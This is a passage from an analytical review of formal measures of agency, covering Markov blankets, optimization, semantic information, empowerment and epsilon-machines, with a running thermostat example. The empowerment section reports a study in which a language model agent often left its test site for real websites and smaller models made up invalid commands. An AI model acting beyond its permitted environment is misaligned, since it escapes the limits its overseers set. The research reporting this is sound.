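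Simple cases in discrete time show why. Suppose someone tosses a coin every second, and a lamp and a fan each copy the previous toss. The lamp and fan don't influence each other, but their states always match, and knowing the current toss doesn't change that. In the thermostat, by contrast, the room and heater each completely control the other's next state, yet they are statistically independent at any one moment, even without conditioning on a blanket.

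The step from blanket to inference has problems too. It uses a quantity called free energy,

F(b, z) = −ln p(b, z) + D[q(s | z) ‖ p(s | b, z)]

where q is the "belief" about the outside that the internal states encode, and D measures how far this belief is from the actual distribution. Friston's lemma states that the motion of the internal and active states always follows the slope of some such F. Biehl and colleagues give a counterexample that has a blanket by both definitions. One can rescue the lemma by letting q depend on the blanket as well, but then it becomes trivial, because one can simply set q equal to p. They add that these errors don't rule out the general idea, and that they don't affect models which assume from the start that an agent minimizes free energy.

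### Whose boundary is it?

Bruineberg and colleagues object to how Markov blankets are interpreted. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", which belong to a scientist's model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be physical boundaries. They argue that the mathematics justifies only the first kind, and that inferring the second from it requires additional philosophical premises.

Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, replies that there is only one kind of blanket, used in two mathematical settings, much as the number 1 has different properties among the whole numbers and among the real numbers. Ramstead also says that the free energy principle offers scientific models of boundaries, to be judged by their usefulness, and doesn't try to find boundaries in nature. This is a reasonable defence of the principle, but it gives up the claim that the boundary is independent of the observer,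 because someone has to choose the model. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) accordingly places the blanket "in the eye of the beholder", while Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, prefer a continuum between useful fictions and real boundaries.

Researchers also disagree about how common blankets are. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium (2022)* finds that, in two standard models of systems far from equilibrium, the inside and outside can lack a direct connection without there being a blanket between them. *On Bayesian Mechanics (2022)* replies that blankets are rare in small systems but ubiquitous in large ones. According to *One person's modus ponens (2022)*, the probability of finding a blanket approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows, although these blankets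 are "soft", meaning they let some influence through.

If nearly every large system contains Markov blankets, finding one is weak evidence that it surrounds an agent.

### Algorithms that look for blankets

Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, accept that even a single element at a single moment has a Markov blanket, so the search for a boundary needs an additional principle. They choose parsimony, by which a good boundary gives a simple description of the whole system.

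Beck and Ramstead's algorithm labels each observed element as environment, boundary or interior. The labels can change over time, so the algorithm can follow a flame as it moves to new material. Each of the three groups has a few hidden variables that summarize its elements' behavior, and the algorithm rules out direct influence between environment and interior. It then searches for the labels and hidden variables that best explain the data, with a penalty for complexity. Beck and Ramstead ran each fit at least ten times and kept the highest-scoring result.

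Beck and Ramstead tested the algorithm on four simulated systems. The first was Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls in which a swinging ball at one end knocks out a ball at the other. Most often, the algorithm labelled the moving balls as the object and the still ones as the environment. In another common solution, the still balls were the boundary, a ball moving on one side was the object, and a ball moving on the other side was the environment. Beck and Ramstead say that people see the cradle both ways too. Even if they do, the same data support two different boundaries.

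On a burning fuse, the algorithm's best-scoring solution picked out the flame, while some other runs picked out the burnt part as the object. On the Lorenz attractor, a chaotic system whose path alternates between circling two centres, the algorithm labelled one side "object" and the other "environment", but the labels could be swapped because the system is symmetric. In a simulation of particles that form a cell-like structure, Beck and Ramstead allowed up to 11 objects and the algorithm found five, including a membrane and a nucleus. When the membrane changed shape, the algorithm gave it a new label.

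None of the four systems contained a trained policy, and the method does not distinguish an agent from a flame. Beck and Ramstead say that their labels are useful for prediction and compression, and they claim no metaphysical significance for them. *Design, Cups, and Blankets (2026)* applies the algorithm to product design, where the blanket is the surface of a cup, and stresses that the search has no guidance about what the blanket should mean.

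Other algorithms look for blankets in Pearl's sense, around a variable that the user names. *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption (2026)* tests whole sets of variables at once to handle those that are informative only in combination. In the thermostat description with room and "right", for example, neither variable alone predicts the room's next temperature, so a search that adds one variable at a time would stop without finding either. But these algorithms don't find the agent, because the user has already chosen what to put a blanket around.

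### Entities as patterns in space and time

All of these methods except Beck and Ramstead's give the individual a fixed set of variables. Biehl and Polani drop that restriction in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns (2017)*. They lay out a system's whole history as a grid, with one column for each variable and one row for each time step. A spatiotemporal pattern is any selection of cells together with their values. It can include one variable at one time and a different variable later, just as a moving animal occupies different places at different times.

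Most such patterns are arbitrary, so something must pick out the entities among them. Biehl's thesis, *Formal approaches to a definition of agents (2017)*, uses a measure of integration. Divide the pattern into parts and calculate

log₂ [ p(pattern) / (p(part 1) × p(part 2) × …) ]

This value is positive if the parts occur together more often than they would by chance. The pattern is an entity if the value is positive for every possible division, which means that no part is independent of the rest. A pattern made up of the thermostat and the clock next door fails this test, because the two are independent.

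In the thermostat example, the pattern "heater off now, heater on next" has probability ¼, exactly the product of its parts' probabilities, so the heater is not an entity. "Room cold now, heater on next" has probability ½, twice the product, so it scores 1 bit and is an entity. One can extend this pattern indefinitely: room cold, heater on, room warm, heater off, and so on. It is a signal that passes back and forth between room and heater. A second, independent signal travels the other way round at the same time. The complete history of room and heater consists of these two independent signals, so it scores 0. Surprisingly, then, the loop that Krakauer and colleagues' measure picks out is not an entity here.

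This result also depends on the choice of variables. When the variables are "room" and "right", the complete history no longer divides into independent parts. Even the weakest division leaves 1 bit, so the whole system is an entity.

Biehl and Polani also define what it means for an entity to act, which is difficult in a system whose rule determines everything. Roughly, an entity acts at a given moment if the system has another possible history in which an entity has the same surroundings at that moment but continues differently. The surroundings alone then don't determine what happens next. The thermostat's signal meets this condition because, when the heater is off, the room may be cold or warm, and the heater's next state differs accordingly. These are only apparent actions, since the definition doesn't require a goal. Other criteria for entities are also possible, and Biehl and Polani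 mention integration and organizational closure, in which the parts of a pattern produce one another.

Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, looks at what happens when someone changes part of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells like the Game of Life, by hand. A region passes its information on to a later region if a short program can locate the later region and if, for at least three quarters of all possible changes to the earlier region, one can work out the change from the later region with only a few extra bits. Two regions are separate if changes to one leave almost no trace in the other.

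This makes it possible to count exact copies, even though comparing their contents cannot tell them apart. Under the parity rule, a cell turns on exactly when an odd number of its four neighbours are on. Doubrovinski proves that a square pattern with sides of q cells splits into four separate individuals by step q. Another proof shows that two systems can contain different individuals even when they have identical histories and the same record of which cells depend on which.

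Not needing an observer to mark out the regions in advance is real progress. But the grid of cells and the set of possible interventions are still given, and the results hold only under recodings that preserve both. Someone also has to set the threshold for "a few bits". Doubrovinski's test for a preferred scale, which checks whether a region is shielded from the cells around it, also identifies no special region under the parity rule, because every region of the same shape gets the same result.

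### What changes when the boundary moves

The boundary between an agent and its environment can be a convention and still affect the theory built on it. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, discusses programs that learn to play video games from the screen. Such a program usually shrinks the image first, and we can count this step as part of either the program or the game. The learning algorithm does the same thing either way, but the optimal value function Q*, the expected sum of rewards after a given action followed by the best possible play, generally depends on this choice.

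Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely situations, A and B, and one available action, which earns 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner can't tell A and B apart and predicts 0.5 for both. If A and B are separate states of the environment, their true values are 1 and 0, so the prediction is wrong each time, and a standard theorem guarantees only that the average reward is at least 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5. If the boundary lies after the step that merges A and B, the environment has a single state with a random reward, so the prediction is exactly right and the guarantee rises to 0.5.

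If a second action earns 1 in B and 0 in A, the best policy also depends on the boundary. Under the first boundary, the best policy switches between the actions and always earns 1. Under the second, no policy can average more than 0.5. A learner that picks one action and sticks to it is therefore optimal under the second boundary but badly flawed under the first.

The inherent Bellman error shifts in the same way. Many algorithms improve an estimate of Q* by replacing each value with the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Their guarantees often assume that the learner can represent the improved estimate, and the inherent Bellman error measures how far this assumption fails. Whether the assumption holds can depend on which side of the image-shrinking step the agent's boundary is drawn.

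Jiang's remedy is to state assumptions only in terms of the learner's predictions on data it could naturally encounter, since those predictions are the same wherever the boundary lies. A reply to Abel and colleagues would need this kind of invariance, though Jiang establishes it for performance guarantees rather than for agency.

### Where a language model agent might end

A language model receives a text, called its context, and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. A sampler picks one and adds it to the context, and the model runs again. In an agent, a surrounding program also lets the model use tools, such as a web browser or a file of notes. We could draw the boundary of this system in several places, and the measures above apply very differently depending on which we choose.

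By "the model", most people mean the weights. But frozen weights have no entropy, so their A*, the measure from Krakauer and colleagues, is 0 bits. Until the program starts to cut old text, each context contains all of the previous one, so the context's A* is as high as it can be. Unfortunately, the same is true of any log file that only grows, no matter who writes in it.

How much an agent seems to determine its own behaviour depends partly on whether its boundary includes the sampler. Suppose the model gives two continuations a probability of ½ each. Choosing between them takes 1 random bit, which comes from the environment if the sampler's random number generator is outside the boundary, and from the agent if the generator and its internal state are inside. If the sampler always takes the most likely continuation, it usually needs no random bit.

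Tools extend the agent's boundary, as the room did for the thermostat. If the agent writes a plan in a file, loses it from its context and reads it again later, the file has preserved the plan in the meantime. Including the file in the system therefore makes the system's current state a better predictor of its future states. The same argument applies to a web page that the agent edits and later consults, and to a user who remembers what the agent said.

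Markov blankets don't settle where an agent's boundary lies either. The text going in and out of the model is a natural blanket, since it is the model's only contact with the world. But if each layer of a network takes input only from the layer before it, then while the network processes a fixed text, every layer is also a blanket between the layers below and those above. Beck and Ramstead also define an object's type by everything that crosses its blanket, including the environment's responses, so the same model would be a different type of object with a different set of users.

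Many copies of a model can also run at once. By Doubrovinski's approach, two copies with separate conversations are separate individuals because a change to one conversation doesn't affect the other. If the copies exchange messages, changes can pass between them, and this reason for counting them as two no longer holds. But a change to the stored weights from which both copies start affects both, just as a change to a parent pattern before it splits affects both resulting patterns. The number of agents therefore depends on whether one intervenes on the conversations or on the weights.

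## Convergence on a target and self-maintenance

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) avoids placing a boundary between an agent and its surroundings by treating both as one system and looking at where it ends up. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, its basin of attraction, despite disturbances along the way. A crew building a house in a sealed chamber, together with their food and materials, is an optimizing system. If someone knocks down a wall at night, the crew rebuilds it the next day. Billiard balls in motion are not an optimizing system, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest.

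Flint also describes a program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess x and repeatedly replaces it with

x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2)

until the guess has almost stopped changing. According to Flint, one can overwrite x with any number while the program is running and it will still arrive at √2. That isn't quite true. It works for almost any positive number below 15.87, but from −1 the program settles on −√2, and from 0 it doesn't move at all. From 16 it jumps to −0.256 and then settles on −√2, and from 100 the guesses grow without limit. Flint does say that every basin has an edge, and here the edge is much closer than it looks.

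A marble in a bowl also meets the definition. It ends up at the bottom wherever someone releases it, and a nudge only delays it. Flint accepts such cases, including a ball in a valley, and says they differ from agents in degree. If a robot has the task of getting the ball to the bottom, the ball gets there even when a barrier blocks its path. The robot also makes the system easier to retarget, because flipping one sign in its code could make it carry the ball to the highest point instead, while no comparably small change makes a ball roll uphill.

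*Defining optimization* calls such cases "boring optimization" and points out that most people care about optimization because it is unusual or impressive. Dovetail, a group that works on the foundations of agency, says that agents, unlike a ball rolling into a valley, are "trying" to make changes. That is surely what people find missing from the marble, but the word "trying" doesn't specify what to measure.

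### The bottle cap

A bottle cap is a harder case for many definitions. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Filan considers the idea that a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or acted randomly. Water stays in a bottle far more reliably with a cap on, so by that definition the cap optimizes for water in the bottle, even though it is just a rigid object that somebody designed for that purpose.

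One reply is that "rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description of the cap than "optimizer". Filan is uneasy about this reply and gives a second case that it doesn't cover. A liver is complicated, and its owner's bank balance would be much lower without it, but livers don't optimize bank balances. The definition also wrongly excludes some optimizers, as *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* points out, because they make no difference to the outcome. Suppose a backup thermostat takes over whenever the main one fails. The main thermostat controls the room's temperature, but the room would be just as warm without it.

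Flint gives two reasons for not counting a bottle cap as an optimizer. The target set, all the water inside, is no smaller than the set of starting points, and a molecule moved outside has no tendency to return. Both points are correct if the description records only whether each molecule is inside or outside. But if it also records where in the bottle the water is, a shaken bottle passes the test. The water settles at the bottom from any arrangement, and the cap helps by stopping some of it from spilling. Flint could accept this and still deny that the cap is an optimizer. On this view only whole systems optimize, and a part such as a cap or a liver does not, just as neither a planet nor its star does the orbiting alone.

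A commenter on Filan's post imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with its own manufacturing arms. It would stay on the bottle in a far wider range of circumstances than an ordinary cap, even against people determined to remove it. This seems to me the best of the replies

, because it makes the verdict testable by varying the circumstances, although someone still has to decide which circumstances to try. Filan wants a definition that refers to a system's inner workings, so that one could recognize an optimizer without running it. In a later review of the post, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had found one.

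### A thermostat that settles

The four-state thermostat fails Flint's test because it never converges on a smaller set of states, whichever pair of variables describes it. Each state has exactly one predecessor, so if all four are possible at the start, all four remain possible.

This verdict is odd, since thermostats are a standard example of control. It arises because the description's four states cover only the cycling inside the thermostat's band, between 66 and 70 degrees, and leave out the states from which the system would converge on that band. In a house at 50 degrees, Bennett's thermostat heats the rooms until they reach the band and then keeps them near it. Flint allows a repeating cycle as a target and gives a satellite in orbit as an example, but elsewhere says that a satellite is not an optimizing system, because after a nudge it stays in its new orbit. The second statement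 fits the definition better, since a cycle can be a target only if the system returns to it from outside.

Now suppose the room can be comfortable as well as cold or warm. The heater turns on after the room has been cold and off after it has been comfortable or warm. When the heater is on, the room gets one level warmer, up to a maximum of warm. When the heater is off, a warm room cools to comfortable, and a comfortable or cold room stays the same.

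| Room and heater now | Next step | Steps until it settles |
|---|---|---|
| cold, off | cold, on | 4 |
| cold, on | comfortable, on | 3 |
| comfortable, on | warm, off | 2 |
| warm, on | warm, off | 2 |
| warm, off | comfortable, off | 1 |
| comfortable, off | comfortable, off | 0 |

If all six states are equally likely at the start, the entropy falls from 2.58 bits to 1.92, 1.25, 0.65 and finally 0. This system passes the test, and the thermostat contributes to the result, because a cold room would stay cold if the heater were stuck off.

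Without its labels, the same table could also describe a wind-up toy running down, just as the four-state table could describe a clock. The test also needs a time limit and a standard for how small the target must be. Flint notes that any sealed system eventually decays into a uniform gas, and suggests either fixing a time T or assuming an outside power source.

### Where the starting point goes

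*The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) also links goals to this kind of narrowing but draws a different conclusion. If many starting states lead to one final state, the final state no longer shows where the system began. The basic laws of physics are reversible, so this information can't disappear and must have moved somewhere the observer isn't tracking. Goal-directed behaviour therefore requires an open subsystem whose entropy falls, and whether it falls depends on what the observer includes in the subsystem.

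Samengo's example is a gas in two chambers connected by a door. A demon, from a thought experiment by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, opens the door only for molecules moving from right to left. If there are 100 molecules, each equally likely to start on either side, and we count only which side each is on, the gas's entropy falls from 100 bits to 0, as if its goal were to shrink into the left chamber. But the demon's memory now holds the 100 bits about where the molecules started. If the system includes the demon, its entropy hasn't changed, and there is no goal to attribute.

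The same thing happens to the six-state thermostat if someone writes its starting state in a notebook. The room and heater still settle, but the room, heater and notebook together keep all 2.58 bits of information about the starting state.

Flint hopes to avoid drawing a boundary between agent and environment by studying closed systems, but this still requires choosing which variables to track. When a marble comes to rest in a bowl, friction has warmed the bowl, and the exact motions of the molecules still reflect where the marble began. So a closed system never narrows to a smaller set of states when it is described down to its atoms, as Flint recommends. It narrows only for an observer who follows the marble and ignores the heat.

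Samengo also claims the converse, that one can ascribe a goal to any system whose entropy falls. A cup of tea loses entropy as it cools, so one could say that it aims to be lukewarm. However, Samengo argues that people ascribe goals only when the source of order is hard to see or takes too many resources to represent, and when doing so helps them predict. If the demon acted only on some days, "the gas wants to shrink" would be a poor prediction on the others. This view is close to Dennett's intentional stance, and it means that the entropy calculation only partly determines when people ascribe a goal.

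### Information a system needs to survive

Falling entropy doesn't show whether an outcome matters to the system itself. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, try to determine this by asking what information about its environment a system needs to keep existing. They call this semantic information, to distinguish it from syntactic information, which is any correlation between the system and its environment.

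Let X₀ and Y₀ be the states of the system and its environment at the start, and X_τ the state of the system at a later time τ. Viability, the degree to which the system still exists, is the negative of its entropy:

V = −S(X_τ)

The first step is to scramble the correlation between system and environment, replacing the joint distribution p(x₀, y₀) with p(x₀) p(y₀). Each part keeps its own distribution, but neither carries information about the other. Next, one runs the unchanged dynamics forward to τ from both the original and the scrambled start. The loss of viability is

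ΔV = S(X_τ after scrambling) − S(X_τ without scrambling)

Scrambling all the mutual information shows whether it matters for viability, but not how much of it matters. The last step is therefore to scramble only part of it, by grouping states of the environment so that the system can no longer tell apart the states within a group. The semantic information is the smallest amount of mutual information that preserves the original viability.

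Rocks score very low because swapping them between fields doesn't change how many crumble within a year. Hurricanes also score very low when moved for an hour to other places with warm water and cool air. Birds that have hidden food score high because they can't find it in a strange forest and are more likely to die.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert also give a numerical example in which an agent starts in the middle of five locations in a row and knows which one contains food. This knowledge amounts to log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. But the agent can eat anything within one step, so it doesn't need to distinguish the three middle locations. Grouping them leaves probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, or about 1.37 bits, and the agent does just as well. The other 0.95 bits are meaningless to it. In a variant where the agent moves away from the food, the information has negative value, so the measure can represent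 mistakes.

A second version scrambles the information the system acquires over time rather than the information it has at the start. It uses transfer entropy, I(X′; Y | X), which Krakauer and colleagues call environmental determination.

### How intrinsic is the measure?

Kolchinsky and Wolpert call their definition intrinsic because it uses the dynamics of the system and its environment rather than a goal that a scientist assigns. Yet they also say the scientist determines the viability function "exogenously". They defend this choice by arguing that viability applies to anything from a rock to a galaxy, and that almost any other goal requires continued existence. *The Physics of Life* (2025) goes further and describes viability as an emergent property of the dynamics.

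Entropy is a questionable stand-in for existence. A heater stuck off has zero entropy, so by this measure it is more viable than a working one that switches on and off. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that low entropy is necessary but not sufficient, and that a system could keep its entropy low while losing its identity, since a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy. One alternative is to measure the probability that a system stays within a set of viable states, but someone has to specify that set, which is extremely hard even when the system is a bacterium.

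An analyst must still choose how to split the world into system and environment, which time τ to use, and which starting distribution to use. The four-state thermostat shows how much the split matters. Suppose the heater is off at the start and the room is equally likely to be cold or warm. One step later the room is certainly cold. If the room is the system and the heater is its environment, there is no correlation to scramble, so the room has 0 bits of stored semantic information. The environment can instead be described by whether the heater is "right" for the room. A cold room then goes with "wrong" and a warm one with "right", which is 1 bit of correlation. Scrambling it amounts to switching the heater on half the time, so the room is equally likely to be cold or warm at the next step, and its viability drops by 1 bit. The room now has 1 bit of stored semantic information, although the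 dynamics, starting states and time are the same.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest detecting agents automatically by choosing the split, time and distribution that maximize semantic information. They leave open which of their measures to maximize. For the thermostat, with the heater as the environment, the room scores 0 for every starting distribution and every τ, because its later temperature always depends on only one of the two starting values. A search free to use any variables would therefore select "right" over the room, even though "right" isn't a physical part of anything.

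### A forager with a faulty sensor

The measure looks better on a model where existence has a clearer meaning. *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated forager that burns fuel as it moves and dies when the fuel runs out. It detects food within a distance R, turns toward it, and eats whatever comes within a smaller distance r. The researchers measured viability as expected lifetime and scrambled the information by adding noise η to the turn, from 0 for perfect aim to 1 for a random direction. A turn carries log₂(1/η) bits. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels.

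Moderate noise hardly shortened the forager's life. Beyond a threshold, its lifetime dropped sharply. The threshold follows from geometry:

η_c = arcsin(r/R) / π

If the forager can detect food from twice as far away as it can eat it, η_c is 1/6. Its aim can then be off by up to 30 degrees and it will still pass close enough to eat. Aiming this precisely requires log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits, and further precision barely helps. The threshold was the same at six different speeds, for four ways of searching, and when lifetimes were compared by percentiles instead of the average. A good test should be robust in this way, although all these variations kept survival as the standard.

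Lifetime falls very slightly even below the threshold, because an imprecise forager takes longer routes. Under the strict definition, which allows no loss of viability, every bit would count, and perfect aim carries infinitely many bits. Sowinski and colleagues instead used the point where the curve bends. *Semantic Information in MC* (2024), which applies the measure to cells that follow chemical signals, requires only that viability is not "significantly" reduced. Both approaches require someone to decide how much loss to ignore.

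Other applications keep less of the original procedure. *Exo-Daisy World* (2024) studies a model planet and its life but omits the interventions, so it measures correlation without testing whether the life needs that correlation. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) keeps the interventions and stresses that the result depends strictly on the chosen time.

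### What would a policy need to survive?

The forager's need for information also depends on how easily it can find food. As its speed approaches the point where food replaces the energy spent searching, it becomes effectively immortal even with a completely random sensor. Information about food then stops mattering for survival, although the forager still turns toward food exactly as before.

A frozen policy on a server is a similar case. Scrambling the relation between KataGo's input and the real board would make it play terribly but leave its weights unchanged. If the weights are treated as the system, the network therefore has no more semantic information than a rock. Including its internal activations doesn't help much, because their entropy mostly reflects how varied the board positions are, so a network that processed the same position forever would have the highest viability.

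Viability could also mean that the operator keeps the server running. A language model's answers will rarely affect this during a single conversation. Over a year they might, if the operator withdraws models that customers dislike, and information about what customers want would then count as semantic. But the operator might also withdraw a popular model because it costs too much to run. An agent that had to earn the money for its own server would be much more like the forager.

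One could define viability as success at a task instead, but this brings back the externally assigned goal that Kolchinsky and Wolpert wanted to avoid. In *Causal Leverage Density*, Bartlett (2024) generalizes the framework so that viability no longer has a primary role. This version is easier to apply to technology, but it loses the connection with self-maintenance that made the original a plausible test of agency.

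### Empowerment

Empowerment measures how much an agent *could* affect what it later observes, whether or not this helps it survive. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, motivate it with the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even when they have no bottle to open. If A is an action, or a sequence of actions, and O is what the agent's sensors register afterwards, empowerment is

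E = max I(A; O), over all probability distributions of A

Empowerment is the channel capacity from an agent's actions to its observations, which is the most information its actions could transmit to its sensors. It is a causal measure because it is calculated by setting the actions rather than observing which ones the agent chooses.

If every action has one definite result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable results. In a grid where an agent can move in four directions or stay put, one step in the open gives log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, and one step in a dead end gives 1 bit. Five steps in the open allow 3,125 action sequences but only 61 final positions, which gives log₂ 61 ≈ 5.93 bits.

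The heater in the four-state thermostat has 1 bit of empowerment over the room, since turning it on or off determines the next temperature. It would have the same 1 bit if a coin toss controlled it, because empowerment is a maximum over all possible action distributions and does not depend on the policy the heater actually follows. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) states that the maximizing distribution is used to score a state, not to model behaviour, and that the formula contains no variable for a goal.

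In the six-state version, maximizing empowerment can conflict with the thermostat's goal. With two steps of control over the heater, a cold room can end up cold, comfortable or warm, which gives an empowerment of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. A comfortable or warm room can end up only comfortable or warm, which gives 1 bit. A system that maximized empowerment over two steps would therefore keep the room cold, whereas the thermostat makes it comfortable. With one step of control, all three temperatures have the same empowerment.

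Salge and colleagues hypothesize that organisms without a specific goal behave as if they maximized empowerment. They also warn that an empowerment-maximizing algorithm won't seek out a goal state that offers few options.

Empowerment depends as much on the choice of sensor as on the number of steps. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), a sensor matrix selects which parts of the future state count toward it. The sensor's resolution also matters, as *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) points out. An agent that can stop a marble anywhere along a one-metre track has about 6.6 bits of empowerment if its sensor distinguishes 100 positions, and about 10 if it distinguishes 1,000. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) separates control over observations from control over the world, because an agent that writes directly to its own sensor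 can change what it observes without changing anything else. A language model agent that can edit its own notes has very high empowerment over those notes.

### Empowerment in language model agents

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measured effective empowerment, a variant of empowerment that uses the agent's actual choices instead of the best possible ones. Effective empowerment is the mutual information between an action and the state a random number of steps later, given the current state, averaged over the states the agent visits. They estimated it from records of agents playing text games, browsing websites and using customer-service tools.

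Effective empowerment often tracked ability. When the researchers removed the instruction to reason step by step, it fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. In three of four web domains, its rank correlation with reward across models was between 0.83 and 0.94. In one test, agents had to find a username and password on a hidden page. Typing valid credentials scored 0.268 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.094. True mutual information is never negative, but the estimate can be. The estimator was given no information that logging in was important, so it could be useful for noticing when an agent gains access to something.

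A model can also score high while failing at its task. A Qwen model scored high on Reddit tasks partly because, in 40% of its runs, it left the test site for real websites, where it had a lot of influence but could not complete the task. In a retail test where every model did badly, the smaller models scored higher because they made up invalid commands and received a variety of error messages.

Another problem with the definition is that effective empowerment is 0 for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state, because the action carries no information beyond the state. The thermostat scores 0, and so does a go program that always plays its top-rated move, however strong the program is. Song and colleagues gave their agents many different tasks, which presumably supplied some of the variation the measure needs. Ordinary empowerment avoids this problem, but only because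 it ignores the policy.

Neither version can identify a goal, because opposite goals can require equal amounts of influence. In *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026) prove that successful regulation requires a minimum of causal information when challenges are unpredictable, call for different responses and have no other route to the output. They also construct controllers with identical information profiles but opposite results. Something similar happens when the wires of the four-state thermostat are reversed. The heater then turns on after the room is warm and off after it is cold, so a warm room with the heater on stays warm forever, and a cold room with the heater off stays cold. In both the original and the reversed thermostat, 1 bit passes from room to heater and 1 bit from heater to room at each step.

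## Epsilon-machines and the smallest predictive model

Most of the measures so far start from states that an observer has already chosen. Computational mechanics, a branch of physics, instead derives the states from a record of what a process does. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) prove that of all the sets of states that predict a process as well as possible, exactly one uses the least memory. This comes close to removing the observer's choice of states.

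### Causal states

Suppose someone logs the room temperature in the four-state thermostat example but not the heater's state. The readings are cold, cold, warm, warm, and then repeat. The latest reading isn't enough to predict the next one, because either temperature can follow a cold reading. The last two readings are enough: "warm, cold" is followed by cold, "cold, cold" by warm, "cold, warm" by warm, and "warm, warm" by cold. Earlier readings don't improve the prediction, so every possible past falls into one of four classes.

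Shalizi and Crutchfield call these classes causal states. Two pasts belong to the same causal state when they give the same probabilities for every possible future:

P(future | past 1) = P(future | past 2)

An epsilon-machine consists of the causal states and the probabilities of moving from one to another, along with the reading that each move produces. For the room it is a ring of four states, each leading to the next with probability 1. The statistical complexity C is the entropy of the causal state σ, or the average amount of memory that the best prediction needs:

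C = S(σ)

The room's four causal states are equally likely, so C is 2 bits. A log of the clock hand's position also has four causal states and a C of 2 bits. For any process that repeats every n steps, C is log₂ n bits.

Complexity in this sense differs from randomness. A heater controlled by coin tosses has a single causal state, because no past changes the odds of the next toss. A heater stuck in one position also has a single causal state, so both have a complexity of 0 bits.

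The memory needed for prediction also differs from the information that passes from past to future. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (Barnett and Crutchfield, 2014) describes a process that would correspond to a heater that always turns off after being on, and is equally likely to be on or off after being off. The best prediction requires remembering whether the heater was last on or off, which takes 0.918 bits. The mutual information between its entire past and future is only about 0.25 bits. This mutual information is also the heater's A*, the measure of individuality from Krakauer and colleagues, so A* can be well below the memory that prediction needs.

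The word "causal" is a little misleading. Shalizi and Crutchfield use it in the weakest sense they can, meaning only that one kind of event reliably follows another. Brodu (2011) points out in *Reconstruction of Epsilon-Machines in Predictive Frameworks and Decisional States* that sneezing and coughing predict illness well but don't cause it. In the room's log, two readings predict the next one perfectly, but it is the heater, which the log leaves out, that warms the room.

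### The uniqueness theorem

There are many other ways to sort pasts into classes. One could sort them by the last reading, by the last ten, or by how many cold readings they contain. Let ρ be the class that some rival method assigns to the past, and let S(A | B) be the uncertainty about A that remains for someone who knows B. Then for any number L of future readings,

S(next L readings | ρ) ≥ S(next L readings | σ)

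so no rival predicts better than the causal states. If a rival predicts equally well for every L, then S(ρ) ≥ S(σ), so it needs at least as much memory. And if it also needs no more memory, it consists of the same classes under different names, except perhaps for pasts that have probability zero.

A class that mixes pasts from two causal states must average their different predictions, which increases uncertainty. Any other grouping of pasts that predicts as well as the causal states must therefore subdivide them, which never saves memory. For example, a model that also tracks whether the room's current cycle is odd- or even-numbered has eight classes and needs 3 bits, but predicts no better.

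Renaming the readings one for one changes none of this. A log of room and heater has four causal states and a statistical complexity of 2 bits, and so does a log of room and "right". Statistical complexity is therefore the kind of invariant that the argument about frames of reference lacked, but it stays the same under so many changes that it can't distinguish the thermostat from the clock.

The theorem also depends on how much of the future the model must predict. Shalizi and Crutchfield note that causal states are optimal for the hardest task, predicting futures of every length. Predicting only the room's next reading requires just two classes, "cold next" and "warm next", and 1 bit. Shalizi and Crutchfield also point out that the two directions of time can have different complexities. *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) reviews the reverse epsilon-machine, which reads the record backwards.

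These requirements seem easy to defend, because predicting everything predictable with no wasted memory is a much less arbitrary standard than preferring one diagram over another. But the standard is for models of a process and doesn't refer to agents.

### What the theorem takes as given

The theorem applies only after someone has decided what to record and how often. The following logs all come from the same four-state thermostat.

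| What the log records | The repeating pattern | Causal states | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| room, every step | cold, cold, warm, warm | 4 | 2 bits |
| heater, every step | off, on, on, off | 4 | 2 bits |
| whether the heater is right, every step | no, yes | 2 | 1 bit |
| room, every second step | cold, warm | 2 | 1 bit |
| room, every fourth step | always the same | 1 | 0 bits |

If the thermometer is wrong 10% of the time, a long enough log still shows where the room is in its cycle, so there are still four causal states and 2 bits. This tolerance for errors is an advantage over Kolmogorov complexity, which requires reproducing every error exactly.

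Shalizi and Crutchfield list several other assumptions. One is that we know the exact probability of every sequence of readings, of every length. Another is that the process is stationary, meaning that these probabilities don't change over time.

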